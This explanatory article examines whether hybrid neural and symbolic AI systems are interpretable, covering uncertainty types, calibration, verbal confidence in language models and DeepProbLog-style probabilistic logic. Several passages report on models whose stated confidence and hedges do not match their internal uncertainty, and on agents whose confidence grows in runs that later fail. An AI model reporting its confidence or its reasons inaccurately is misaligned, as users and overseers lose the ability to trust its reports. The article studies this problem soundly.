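# Systems that join neural networks to cognitive and probabilistic models, and whether they make AI decisions easier to interpret

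## What these systems are and what a faithful explanation would be

A hybrid system is an AI system in which a neural network turns a raw input, such as a photograph or a paragraph of text, into uncertain statements about the world, and a separate reasoning stage turns those statements into a decision. The reasoning stage is explicit, meaning that a person can read it. It may consist of logical rules, fuzzy rules (which deal in degrees of truth), a probabilistic program (code that describes how chance events produce what we observe), or a formal model of how people decide. Researchers call the system neurosymbolic when this stage consists of logic or programs. Hybrid systems appeal partly because networks process pixels well and rules can keep a decision within the law. They are also supposed to be interpretable, meaning that people can see why the system decided as it did, but this claim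 is more contested.

### From a camera image to a decision

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a car that must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian, simplified from a research dataset of dashcam images. A neural network called the concept extractor first processes the image and outputs a probability for each concept on a short list, where a concept is a property with a human-readable name. For one image, the network gives "red light" a probability of 0.9 and "pedestrian" a probability of 0.2.

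The reasoning layer receives these numbers and holds the rule:

$$\text{stop} \Leftrightarrow (\text{red light} \lor \text{pedestrian})$$

Its job is to map the concepts to a label, the final output that the system has to get right, in this case "stop" or "go". A layer that works with probabilities computes

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{c} p(y \mid c)\, p(c \mid x)$$

where $x$ is the image, $y$ the label and $c$ one complete combination of concept values. Two yes-or-no concepts make four combinations. The rule gives "stop" a probability of 1 in the three combinations that contain a red light, a pedestrian or both, and a probability of 0 in the one that contains neither. The network supplies the probability of each combination. Other designs approximate the rule with fuzzy logic. If the extractor puts all its probability on a single combination, the probabilistic and the fuzzy versions return the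 same label as ordinary logic; they can come apart once the extractor is unsure, so a good deal hangs on how the system handles the 0.9 and the 0.2.

Finally, the system outputs its decision with an explanation, "stop, because there is a red light (0.9)". This explanation doesn't require a second model because it only reports values that the system computed while predicting the label.

Marking every red light and every pedestrian in every image is expensive, so developers usually train these systems only on labels for the final output. Whoever wrote the rule chose the name "red light", and training may do nothing to tie that name to red lights. Researchers call it a reasoning shortcut when a system gets its labels right but its concepts have the wrong meanings.

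### What the 0.9 and the 0.2 mean

A probability of 0.2 for "pedestrian" can reflect two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the input, and epistemic uncertainty comes from limited knowledge. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference with a coin toss and a vocabulary question. Nobody can do better than even odds on a fair coin. Someone who knows no Swahili is just as unsure whether the word "kichwa" means head or tail, but can look it up in a dictionary. For the car, rain on the lens that blurs a figure into the background would cause aleatoric uncertainty, and a pedestrian in a carnival costume unlike anything in the training images would cause epistemic uncertainty.

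More information can reduce some kinds of uncertainty but not others. Hüllermeier and Waegeman concede that this difference may be irrelevant if the machine has to decide immediately. It matters when the machine can decline to decide, wait or collect more information, as when a car slows down to look again.

Researchers usually distinguish epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty by asking whether more data would reduce it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman found "reducible" blurry, because adding a new feature to the input can resolve an ambiguity that looked irreducible. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that this test can fail. Suppose that a hidden coin has landed on one side. All the training data come from region A, where the labels are random and unrelated to the coin. In region B, the label is the side the coin landed on. A system that must predict a label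 in region B faces one bit of uncertainty, all of which the field's standard measure counts as epistemic. No amount of data from region A reduces this uncertainty, but a single observation from region B removes it. Young therefore splits epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data can reduce and a part that only data from a different source can reduce. A self-driving car trained only on daytime footage may face the second kind at night, when more daytime images would not reduce its uncertainty.

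Calibration is a separate matter. It is the agreement between stated confidence and the frequency of being right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, put it this way: of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be correct. For the car, among all images to which the network assigns a pedestrian probability of 0.2, one in five should contain a pedestrian. The common summary figure is the expected calibration error. To compute it, one sorts $n$ predictions into $M$ bins by confidence, compares accuracy with average confidence inside each bin $B_m$, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the size of its bin:

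$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\, \bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose that the red-light detector makes 200 predictions, 100 with confidence 0.9 and 100 with confidence 0.6. It gets 80 of the first hundred right and 65 of the second. With the two groups in separate bins the error is

$$\tfrac{100}{200}\,|0.80-0.90| + \tfrac{100}{200}\,|0.65-0.60| = 0.05 + 0.025 = 0.075$$

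If wider bins group all 200 together, average confidence is 0.75, accuracy is 0.725, and the error drops to 0.025. The detector hasn't changed, but its overconfidence in one group now offsets its underconfidence in the other. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) lists this sensitivity to the number of bins, along with a built-in bias, among the known defects of binned estimates. Other problems remain however the bins are chosen. For example, if a detector's 0.9-confidence predictions are right every time by day and 80% of the time at night, they are perfectly calibrated on an even mix of the two, but still overconfident for a passenger at night.

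Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that the deep image networks of the time were overconfident, and this became a rule of thumb. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, tested newer designs and found that they tended to be underconfident on familiar images. One of these, ConvNeXt, classified 86.2% of those images correctly with a calibration error of 0.094, while the older Vision Transformer reached 81.8% with an error of 0.038. A simple correction after training cut ConvNeXt's error to 0.016. Under heavy image corruption, however, the same kind of correction made another new network, EVA, worse calibrated. This is a problem for hybrid systems, because a reasoning layer that accepts the network's confidence scores as given cannot detect on its own that a score of 0.9 corresponds to a different accuracy in fog.

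### Where the combination came from, and what "cognitive" means

*Neural-Symbolic Learning and Reasoning* (Besold, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues, 2017) traces the idea back to 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts showed how networks of idealised neurons could compute Boolean logic. Later researchers worked in a cycle. They translated rules into a network, trained it on examples, ran it, and extracted rules from it again. The extracted rules served as the explanation. The car's design is simpler because the rule stays outside the network, in the form in which it was written. These systems also draw on Bayesian cognitive science, which treats human perception and judgement as inference from uncertain evidence by the laws of probability. Besold and colleagues count Bayesian networks, diagrams of how uncertain facts bear on one another, among the main tools for modelling behaviour, alongside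 logic and neural networks.

Researchers in both traditions wanted to understand minds as well as build machines, and many systems that grew out of their work are still called "cognitive". The word covers three rather different things.

A cognitive model, in the strict sense, is a formal account of how people perceive, infer or decide. Its parameters have a psychological meaning, such as how much evidence a person needs before choosing. Researchers fit these parameters to people's behavior in experiments. Because the model can fit that behavior badly, a good fit is some evidence for it.

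A cognitive architecture is more general. It is a fixed set of mechanisms for memory, perception and action that can run many tasks. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026) compares how the two best known, ACT-R and Soar, work. In ACT-R, the contents of a few short-term buffers determine which if-then rules may apply, and ACT-R chooses among those rules by their estimated usefulness. The time it takes to retrieve a memory depends on how active that memory is. When Soar cannot choose between possible operations, it sets up a smaller problem, works on it, and returns the result to the level above. Some architectures arguably qualify in the strict sense too, because researchers have tested them on simulated working-memory and attention experiments, which *Cognitive Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) describes.

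Other designs borrow only an idea from psychology. SOFAI, short for "slow and fast AI", is based on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between quick intuition and slow deliberation. In *Thinking Fast and Slow in AI* (2021), fast solvers answer from past experience, slow solvers reason and search, and a "metacognitive" agent governs which of them handles a problem. The design doesn't have to be fitted to human data, and its slow solver doesn't have to be readable. The slow solver uses explicit symbolic reasoning in *Dual Process Motion Planning* (2026), but in *Language Models Coupled with Metacognition Can Outperform Reasoning Models* (2025) it is a large reasoning model, which is also a neural network.

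So the label "cognitive" is very little help in judging whether a system is interpretable. Even a model that closely fits human behaviour only resembles people, and the explanation shown to users may not match what the system computed.

### The claim of interpretability

Proponents argue that users can inspect the predicted concepts and the inference steps, trace a decision back to the concepts behind it, and possibly correct the system where it went wrong. Marconato and colleagues, who are otherwise severe critics of how these systems learn, list these benefits too, but add that they all depend on the concepts meaning what their names suggest. Mumuni and Mumuni (2024), in *Improving deep learning with prior knowledge and cognitive models*, make the more sweeping claim that both brain-inspired networks and cognitive architectures improve explainability.

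Current projects promise their funders and users systems that explain their decisions. Penn State's *Researchers building manufacturing AI that can explain reasoning to engineers* describes a system, still being built with US Department of Energy funding, that is meant to "show its work". Neural networks will look for defects in photographs of welds, and a knowledge graph (a web of linked facts) will hold the welding rules. If a network detects porosity, the system can follow a link to possible causes, such as too high a travel speed, and suggest an adjustment for the welder to check. The research institute SRI leads TrinityAI, a project for the US military's research agency DARPA that combines deep learning with symbolic deduction. The system is meant to give the rationale for each decision and state how confident it is. SRI will ultimately judge its success by how much the people working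 with it trust it.

Claims of this sort are common, but the testing behind them is patchy. *Symbols and Neurons* (Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, 2026) reviews 273 studies from January 2017 to June 2025 that use symbols to explain or constrain deep networks, and classes 123 of them (45%) as hybrids. The hybrid studies report "traceable reasoning", among other gains. But evaluation methods differ widely across studies, and few studies show their explanations to people.

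### Faithful, or only convincing

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's plausibility, or how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, or how accurately it reflects the process that produced the decision. The distinction matters for SRI's measure because a user's trust responds to plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a plausible explanation unrelated to how the model reached it. That may be the worst outcome, because the judge would rely on the explanation.

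An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would do better with this system because they could use sensible-looking highlights to judge when to believe the answer, even though the highlights would not show what the model relied on.

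The best-known argument for building the explanation into the model comes from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whose *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) criticizes training a second model to explain an opaque first one. If the second model matched the first perfectly, the first would be unnecessary, so the second must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the original 90% of the time, a tenth of its explanations are wrong, and the user cannot tell which ones. Even a second model that matches the original's outputs can misstate the reasons for them. Suppose a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal record. Both correlate with race in the data Rudin discusses, so an explanation model could reproduce the predictions fairly well from race and wrongly indicate that the original used it.

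Her remedy is to restrict the form of the model so that people can read it and the model serves as its own explanation. She denies that this must reduce accuracy. A short list of rules about age and past crimes predicts rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary tool used in American courts that draws on more than 130 factors. But she argues this most firmly for structured data with meaningful features, and grants that interpretability is much harder to define for images.

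Rudin's argument applies to the reasoning layer of a hybrid system but not to its concept extractor. A list of concepts with probabilities is structured data with meaningful features, and a two-line traffic rule that operates on it meets her standard. The network that produces those features from pixels does not, because it is a black box in her sense of a function too complicated for anyone to comprehend.

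Jacovi and Goldberg write that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that somebody has to verify, and this applies even to the reasoning layer. They cite attention weights, which govern how much a network draws on each word. Researchers had treated these weights as a built-in explanation until later work cast doubt on their faithfulness. Asking people whether an explanation looks right cannot establish that it is faithful, so the tests have to examine the system itself. Jacovi and Goldberg also expect faithfulness to be a matter of degree, with explanations that are faithful enough for some tasks or inputs and not for others.

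The explanation "Stop, because there is a red light" implies three things about how the car reached its decision. The first is that a red light in the image raised the value named "red light", though a shortcut might have produced the same value from a pedestrian. The second is that the rule turned this value into the label. In one family of designs that Marconato and colleagues describe, the rule shapes the network during training but plays no part in the decision, so an explanation that cites the rule would report a step that never took place. The third is that the explanation leaves out nothing that mattered, although the 0.2 for a pedestrian may also have contributed. The evidence has to establish, at each stage, whether the thing named in the explanation helped produce the decision.

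## How a neural network expresses uncertainty

A reasoning layer takes the 0.9 for "red light" as given, so it matters how the network produced it. Similar-looking numbers measure different things if they are produced in different ways. An image classifier computes such a number in its last step, developers can average that number over several networks, and a language model can write "90% sure" in its answer.

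### From scores to probabilities

The last layer of a classifier computes a score for each option, which can be any positive or negative number. The softmax function turns the scores $z_1, z_2, \dots$ into probabilities that sum to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The temperature $T$ is normally 1. With two options, such as "red light" and "no red light", the probabilities depend on the difference between the two scores. A difference of about 2.2 gives the higher-scoring option a probability of 0.9.

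Training raises the probability of the correct option. Even after a network classifies almost all its training images correctly, larger scores still improve its training result, so its confidence can outgrow its accuracy. Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues recommended in 2017, corrects for this after training. Developers choose the $T$ that makes the probabilities best fit labeled images kept out of training. If $T$ is 2, the red light's 0.9 becomes 0.75 and the pedestrian's 0.2 becomes 0.33. The more probable option stays the same, so accuracy does not change, but a reasoning layer that combines these numbers or compares them with a threshold may decide differently.

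Developers of hybrid systems often cannot fit a temperature for the red-light detector, because they need images labeled for red lights and have only labels for "stop" and "go". A single temperature also applies to every image, so it cannot lower the network's confidence at night without also lowering it by day.

Changing the temperature cannot fix the other limits of softmax. A network that chooses between red, amber and green must divide all its probability among them, even if the picture shows a neon shop sign. A user also cannot tell from an output of 0.5 for "red light" whether rain has blurred the light or the training images contained no light of this design.

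### Agreement and disagreement between networks

An ensemble can help separate these cases. Developers train the same network design several times from different random starting weights and average the outputs. The networks tend to agree when the training data determine the answer, but may differ when they don't.

Monte Carlo dropout imitates an ensemble with one network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of the network's units at each step, so that the network does not come to depend on any one of them. Developers normally turn it off after training, but in Monte Carlo dropout they leave it on, run the same image through the network many times, and treat the varying outputs as an ensemble. This avoids training several networks, although the variants share their weights and may differ less than separately trained networks would.

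The usual way to analyze such outputs is through entropy, $H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$, which is 0 bits for a certain outcome and 1 bit for even odds between two. For $M$ networks with outputs $p_m$ and average output $\bar p$, the total splits exactly into two parts:

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} H(p_m)}_{\text{average entropy}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} D_{\text{KL}}(p_m \,\|\, \bar p)}_{\text{disagreement}}$$

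The last term measures how far the individual outputs lie from their average. Researchers commonly read the average entropy as aleatoric uncertainty and the disagreement as epistemic. Suppose that two networks estimate the probability of a pedestrian:

| Outputs | Average | Total (bits) | Average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

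In the top row, the two networks make fairly confident predictions that contradict each other, as might happen with the pedestrian in a carnival costume. More training images of people in costume could reduce the disagreement. In the bottom row, both predictions are uncertain because the image is ambiguous, as with a figure blurred by rain. A reasoning layer that receives only the average gets 0.5 in both cases, so its rules cannot treat them differently.

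Averaging can lose information, and it can also produce a harmful decision. *An Introduction to Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Henning, 2026) describes a road that splits in two, where half the human drivers in the middle lane steer left and half steer right. More recordings would not remove this uncertainty, and a system that averaged the steering angles would steer toward the divider.

The split is also less reliable than the exact equation makes it look. If every network in the ensemble learned from the same daytime footage, they may all misread a night scene in the same way, and their disagreement will be close to zero. In Young's hidden coin example, by contrast, the disagreement is large, but more data of the same kind would never shrink it. Knowing the type of uncertainty also doesn't settle what to do about it. In Henning's example, dust and an impurity look identical to a factory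 camera. More labels will not help the network tell them apart, but a person can do so by picking up the part and turning it.

Some networks output their uncertainty about a probability directly, as a Dirichlet distribution or a belief function. Some developers train the members of an ensemble to differ from one another, to expose wrongly learned concepts.

### Words and meanings

Sometimes the concept extractor is a language model. Imagine that it reads a witness's rambling statement about a collision and has to report the color of the traffic light. It writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and draws each from a softmax over its vocabulary. The cheapest measure of confidence averages the probabilities of the tokens it wrote. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) uses this formula:

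$$c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

where $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the answer, $y_{<t}$ the tokens before it and $x$ the input. It requires no extra computation, but it mixes up uncertainty about the facts with uncertainty about the phrasing. A model that is torn between "Red" and "The light was red" will give each opening a modest probability, though nothing about the light is in doubt.

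Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed semantic entropy in 2023 to deal with this. The system samples several answers to the same question, groups those that mean the same thing, and computes the entropy over the groups. Suppose ten samples give "Red" four times, "The light was red" four times and "Green" twice. The entropy over the three wordings is 1.52 bits. Grouping the answers by meaning gives eight for red and two for green, which lowers the entropy to 0.72 bits. The method requires extra sampling and a second model to judge which answers are equivalent. It measures only how stable the answers are, so the entropy is zero even if the model gives the same wrong answer ten times.

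Developers can also ask the model to state its confidence, as a percentage or in phrases such as "I think". This works even when the company that runs the model does not release token probabilities. But the model generates "90% sure" in the same way as any other text, so its stated confidence may not match its token probabilities. Small models may not produce a usable number at all. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* piloted three prompt templates on five items, and the best template got a readable confidence score from the model SmolVLM only once.

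### Do the words match the internal uncertainty?

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, devised the test that most later studies build on. It compares two numbers for each claim $A_n$ in an answer. Decisiveness is the probability that a reader would assign to the claim, going only by how the answer puts it, and a judge model estimates this. Confidence comes from resampling. The model answers the question 20 more times, and its confidence is the share of those answers that do not contradict the claim. An answer with $N$ claims scores

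$$F = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \bigl|\text{dec}(A_n) - \text{conf}(A_n)\bigr|$$

If the model writes "The light was red" with no hedge, its decisiveness is 1. If 8 of the 20 further answers contradict it, the model's confidence is 0.6, and the answer also scores 0.6. "The light was probably red" would score 1 if readers took "probably" to mean 0.6. Yona and colleagues call this match between wording and confidence faithfulness, but it doesn't show what produced the answer.

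Researchers tested five models from the Gemini and GPT families on two sets of factual questions, and averaged the scores so that every level of confidence counted equally. A model that always sounds certain would score 0.5. Without special instructions, the models scored 0.52 to 0.57 because they did not hedge at all. Instructions to express uncertainty raised the best score to 0.70, for Gemini Ultra on one of the question sets. Even then, the hedges correlated only weakly with confidence. The models hedged some answers that they gave consistently, and did not hedge some answers that they kept changing.

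*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona et al., 2025) extended the test to 16 models and 10 datasets. Average scores ran from 0.36 to 0.54 without instructions and from 0.50 to 0.62 with the best simple prompt for each dataset. The paper also introduced prompts that describe the model as highly aware of its own uncertainty and give examples of hedging language. On the question set PopQA, these prompts raised GPT-4o-Mini's score from 0.57 to 0.75. Human annotators preferred the resulting answers 83% of the time.

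A model that hedged every claim equally, as if each were a coin toss, would also score 0.75 on this scale, even though its hedges would convey no information. Part of the gain from the new prompts could therefore come from models hedging every claim more. Correlations are more informative, and with the simpler prompts, 14 of the 16 models showed no statistically significant correlation between average decisiveness and average confidence across datasets.

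*MetaFaith* also shows that this match differs from calibration, which compares confidence with accuracy. Liu and colleagues tested calibration methods on four models, each with four datasets. Temperature scaling raised the match in eight of the 16 combinations, lowered it in five and left three unchanged. Two newer methods lowered it in every case, from between 0.51 and 0.62 to below 0.30.

Newer models have not closed the gap. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that current leading models get 0.5 to 0.7 on the same kind of score. Models might still use hedges consistently in their own way, so that "perhaps" reliably marks a certain level of confidence, even if a human reader would assume a different one. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this on 13 models and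 11 datasets. For each phrase, they computed the average internal confidence of the sentences that contained it and checked whether that average held on other data. For GPT-5, it was off by 0.11 on new questions from the same dataset and by 0.26 on other datasets. Gemini 3.1 Pro had smaller errors, 0.08 and 0.12, but its phrases all stood for nearly the same level of confidence, which makes small errors easy to achieve.

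Most of the models ranked their phrases in a similar order across datasets, but much of that consistency came from the contrast between hedged and unhedged sentences. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences, the rank correlation for Qwen3-32B dropped from 0.88 to 0.27. On a new task, a reasoning layer could not rely on a fixed table that turns "probably" into 0.7.

All of this treats consistency under resampling as the model's real confidence, but other measures are possible. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) used output probabilities instead for its eight classification tasks. Across 30 models, the association between these probabilities and stated confidence was again weak on average, though stronger for easier items and more capable base models. Models trained to follow instructions often reported higher confidence and were worse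 calibrated.

The choice of measure does matter for reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) compares three measures of internal confidence on the same chains from seven models. One measure uses token probabilities, another uses the network's hidden states (its internal activations), and the third resamples each step. How decisive a chain sounded correlated at 0.63 with the token-based measure but at only 0.10 with the resampling measure, so there may be no single internal confidence for the words to match.

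Gani and colleagues also studied the effect of training on reasoning chains. After this training, Llama-3.1-8B's decisiveness on graduate-level science questions fell from 0.80 to 0.46, while its token-based confidence rose slightly, from 0.74 to 0.79. The trained model wrote more hesitation and self-correction, but phrases like "wait, let me check" may reflect a habit of style rather than real doubt. Prompts that had worked in *MetaFaith* left the average match between decisiveness and confidence almost unchanged in these reasoning-trained models.

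Unnecessary hedging occurs in ordinary answers too. *"Very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) gives an example in which DeepSeek-V3.1 answers a question about how to bring on a sneeze. It picks the correct answer, looking into sunlight, consistently across samples, yet writes that it is "not completely confident".

Training may work better than prompting. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, sampled a model's answers, added hedges that matched how much the answers varied, and trained the model on the result. They report that this narrows the gap between the model's hedging and the variation in its answers, without changing which answers it tends to give. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) pursues the same goal by rewarding the model during training.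 *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) rewrites the model's answers with suitable hedges without changing the model. Uncertainty over meanings improved the match more than the other signals it tried for choosing the hedge, on all three benchmarks. Hedges based on the variation in a model's answers do not protect against an error that the model repeats every time.

### Acting on uncertainty

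Some systems use uncertainty to decide what to do next. *Interpretable Uncertainty for Adaptive Retrieval and Reasoning in Question Answering* (Dey, Ounis and McDonald, 2026) argues that the right response depends on the kind of uncertainty. A model asked for the head coach of Forest Green Rovers, a minor English football club, may never have learned the name, and should look it up. A model asked about Chelsea has the names of several past coaches in its training data, and might do better to reason about which is the most recent. The paper proposes two small probes that would read the model's hidden states. One would estimate how often a fact appeared in the training data, and the other how evenly the data were divided between competing versions of it. The system would search if the probes suggested missing knowledge, and reason more if they suggested strong conflict between versions.

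The probes are only a proposal. Dey and colleagues tested a simpler method, in which Llama-2-7b-chat, a model from 2023, searched for documents only when its uncertainty was high. With semantic entropy as the trigger, results on factual questions improved by 5.9% over never searching and by 3.3% over always searching. With a trigger based on token entropy, the gains were 4.7% and 2.1%. This is decent evidence for selective search, but the experiment did not test the distinction between missing and conflicting knowledge. Semantic entropy could hardly separate the two by itself, because a model that guesses at the Forest Green coach and a model that wavers between Chelsea coaches both give scattered answers.

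Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Search with Hierarchical Meta-Cognitive Monitoring Inspired by Cognitive Neuroscience*, come closer to testing a response to conflicting evidence. Their monitor watches an agent that searches the web over many steps, and computes two entropies at each step. Searching entropy, $SE$, is high when the retrieved documents fall into several groups with different content. Reasoning entropy, $RE$, is the average entropy of the agent's token choices as it reasons. From past steps in successful runs, the monitor learns how much reasoning entropy to expect for a given set of documents:

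$$\widehat{RE} = a \cdot SE + b$$

If the actual value differs from this by more than two standard deviations, the monitor runs a slower critic model, which compares the situation with stored successes and failures. Both confident reasoning from contradictory documents and hesitant reasoning from documents that agree trigger the critic.

On the strongest of three base models, average accuracy over four benchmarks rose from 57.0% to 63.2%. With a general critic that assessed the agent without these tools, accuracy was 58.6%. On one benchmark, the full system scored 62%, compared with 57% without searching entropy and 53% without the stored experience. Comparing the two uncertainties seems to help, but that benchmark used a sample of 100 questions, so removing searching entropy led to only five fewer correct answers.

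In *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Zhang, Choubey and colleagues, 2026), an agent states its confidence in words. At every step it writes down a number between 0 and 1 and a reason for any doubt, and both stay in its memory. If the number is below a threshold, the agent makes three new attempts that address the stated doubt, then picks an action based on how often it comes up and how confident the agent is in those attempts. Success rose from 63.6% to 74.3% on simulated household tasks and from 29.3% to 42.9% on a simulated shopping site. Sampling several lines of reasoning without this trigger gave 69.5% and 37.1%, so the trigger and the stated doubts can account for only part of the improvement.

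Stated confidence can work as a trigger for a second look even though it matches internal uncertainty poorly, apparently because a threshold only requires successes to rank above failures. In the household tasks, the standard agent's final stated confidence had a very poor calibration error of 0.31, but it was higher for the successful run than for the failed one in about 91% of pairs. A probabilistic reasoning layer that calculates with the 0.9 needs the value itself to be accurate, so stated confidence that is good enough to trigger a second look may still be unfit as an input to the car's rule.

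Reflection can also make an agent's confidence less reliable. Zhang and colleagues found that it often raised the agent's confidence more in runs that later failed than in runs that succeeded. They call this "delusional confirmation".

### Confidence as an explanation

Dey and colleagues present such signals as explanations for users and designers, which is fair for some decisions. If a system searches whenever its semantic entropy passes a threshold, then "searched because the sampled answers varied" faithfully explains the search, but not the answer the system gives afterwards.

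Zhang and colleagues' agent also puts its doubts into words. These stated doubts influence the agent's next attempt because it has to address them. But the higher success rates do not show that the stated doubts caused the low confidence.

The 0.9 helps explain why the car stopped, because the rule used it, but it does not explain why the network gave that number. One detector might respond to the lit lamp and another to the brake lights of the cars waiting ahead, and both could output 0.9 for the same image. Better calibration would not distinguish them. The second detector could be perfectly calibrated on busy roads, where brake lights and red lights usually go together, and still miss a red light at an empty junction.

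A confidence value can indicate how far to rely on a decision. Henning gives the example of a 20% chance of rain, which matters far more to someone planning a wedding than to someone going for a walk. The model has no information about who is using the forecast, but a well-calibrated number lets people weigh the risk against their own stakes, although they may not do this well. In this respect, a confidence value resembles the highlighting system imagined by Jacovi and Goldberg, which was useful without being faithful.

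## Reasoning over uncertain concepts with probabilistic logic

A probabilistic reasoning layer uses the network's 0.9 and 0.2 to calculate the probability of each of the three combinations of concepts in which the rule requires the car to stop. It then adds these three probabilities to get the probability of "stop".

### Adding up the combinations

If the two concepts are independent of each other, the probability of a combination is a simple product:

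| Red light | Pedestrian | Probability | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | stop |
| yes | no | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | stop |
| no | yes | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | stop |
| no | no | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | go |

The three "stop" rows add up to 0.92. With independent concepts, the layer's general formula becomes

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{c\,:\,(c,\,y)\,\models\,K}\;\prod_{i} p(c_i \mid x)$$

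where $K$ is the rule, $c_i$ is the value of concept $i$, and the condition under the sum keeps only the combinations that agree with label $y$ under the rule. Researchers call this weighted model counting. Logicians use the word "model" for an assignment of values that makes a formula true, and here each model counts in proportion to its probability.

Because the calculation is explicit, anyone can check the explanation "stop, because there is a red light" against it. If the pedestrian's probability is set to 0, the result is 0.90 and the car still stops. If the red light's probability is set to 0 instead, the result is 0.20 and the car goes. The explanation is therefore fair for this layer, and it can leave out the pedestrian because the pedestrian did not affect the decision.

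### Learning concepts from decisions

*DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) showed that a network can learn concepts through such a layer without labels for them. It extends ProbLog, a logic programming language in which facts have probabilities, by letting a neural network supply some of these probabilities. Its best-known task, digit addition, became the field's standard test. The system is given two images of handwritten digits and has to output their sum. The program defines addition, and the training images are labeled only with their sums, not with the individual digits. If the sum is 3, the digits must be 0 and 3, 1 and 2, 2 and 1, or 3 and 0, and training raises the total probability of these four pairs. Over many examples, the only way of reading the digits that fits all the sums is usually the correct one.

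For the car, write $r$ for the probability of a red light and $q$ for that of a pedestrian. Then

$$p(\text{stop}) = 1 - (1-r)(1-q), \qquad \frac{\partial p}{\partial r} = 1-q = 0.8, \qquad \frac{\partial p}{\partial q} = 1-r = 0.1$$

Training minimizes $-\ln p(\text{stop})$ on images labeled "stop", which divides both derivatives by 0.92. The loss gradient then has a magnitude of 0.87 for the red-light output and 0.11 for the pedestrian output. Standard backpropagation uses these gradients to compute those for the network's weights. Manhaeve and colleagues describe a game in which a player wins if either of two coins shows heads or a ball drawn from an urn is red. The network gives the same probabilities as before, 0.9 for heads on one coin and 0.2 for heads on the other. The probability of winning is 0.96, and its derivatives for the coins are 0.4 and 0.05, again a ratio of eight to one.

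Most of the credit for a correct "stop" therefore goes to whichever concept already has the higher probability. If the picture actually shows a pedestrian at a green light, this update reinforces the network's mistake. Images labeled "go" can correct it, because "go" requires both concepts to be absent. With the same outputs of 0.9 for the red light and 0.2 for the pedestrian, a "go" label pushes the red-light output down with a strength of 10 and the pedestrian output with a strength of 1.25. But "go" images contain neither red lights nor pedestrians, so the network cannot learn to distinguish the two from these images and may still learn concepts with the wrong meaning.

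In the 2018 experiments, DeepProbLog learned single-digit addition faster and more accurately than an ordinary image network trained to classify each pair of images into one of 19 sums. After training on single digits, it could add three-digit numbers with only a small change to the program. Accuracy was somewhat lower on these, since one misread digit makes the whole sum wrong. NeurASP (2020) combined neural networks with logic in a similar way, using answer set programming, where the programmer states constraints and a solver finds the solutions that satisfy them.

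### Why the sum gets out of hand

Two yes-or-no concepts make four combinations, but 20 make over a million, and two 15-digit numbers can be read in $10^{30}$ ways. Adding up the probabilities of all these cases takes too long, and no known method does it efficiently for every rule. Valentin, Genevès and colleagues (2026) point out in *DPNL* that this difficulty has little to do with how hard the rule is to apply, since adding two numbers or checking a finished Sudoku is easy.

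DeepProbLog's answer is knowledge compilation. It collects the parts of the program that bear on the question, rewrites them as a logical formula, and compiles the formula into a circuit of additions and multiplications. The probabilities enter at the bottom and the answer comes out at the top. For the car, the circuit could be

$$\text{stop} = \text{red light} \lor (\lnot\,\text{red light} \land \text{pedestrian})$$

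which gives $0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.92$ with one multiplication and one addition. The two sides of the "or" exclude each other, so their probabilities can be added. Adding 0.9 and 0.2 directly would give 1.1, because scenes with both a red light and a pedestrian would count twice. The car can use the same circuit for every image, since only the numbers at the bottom change.

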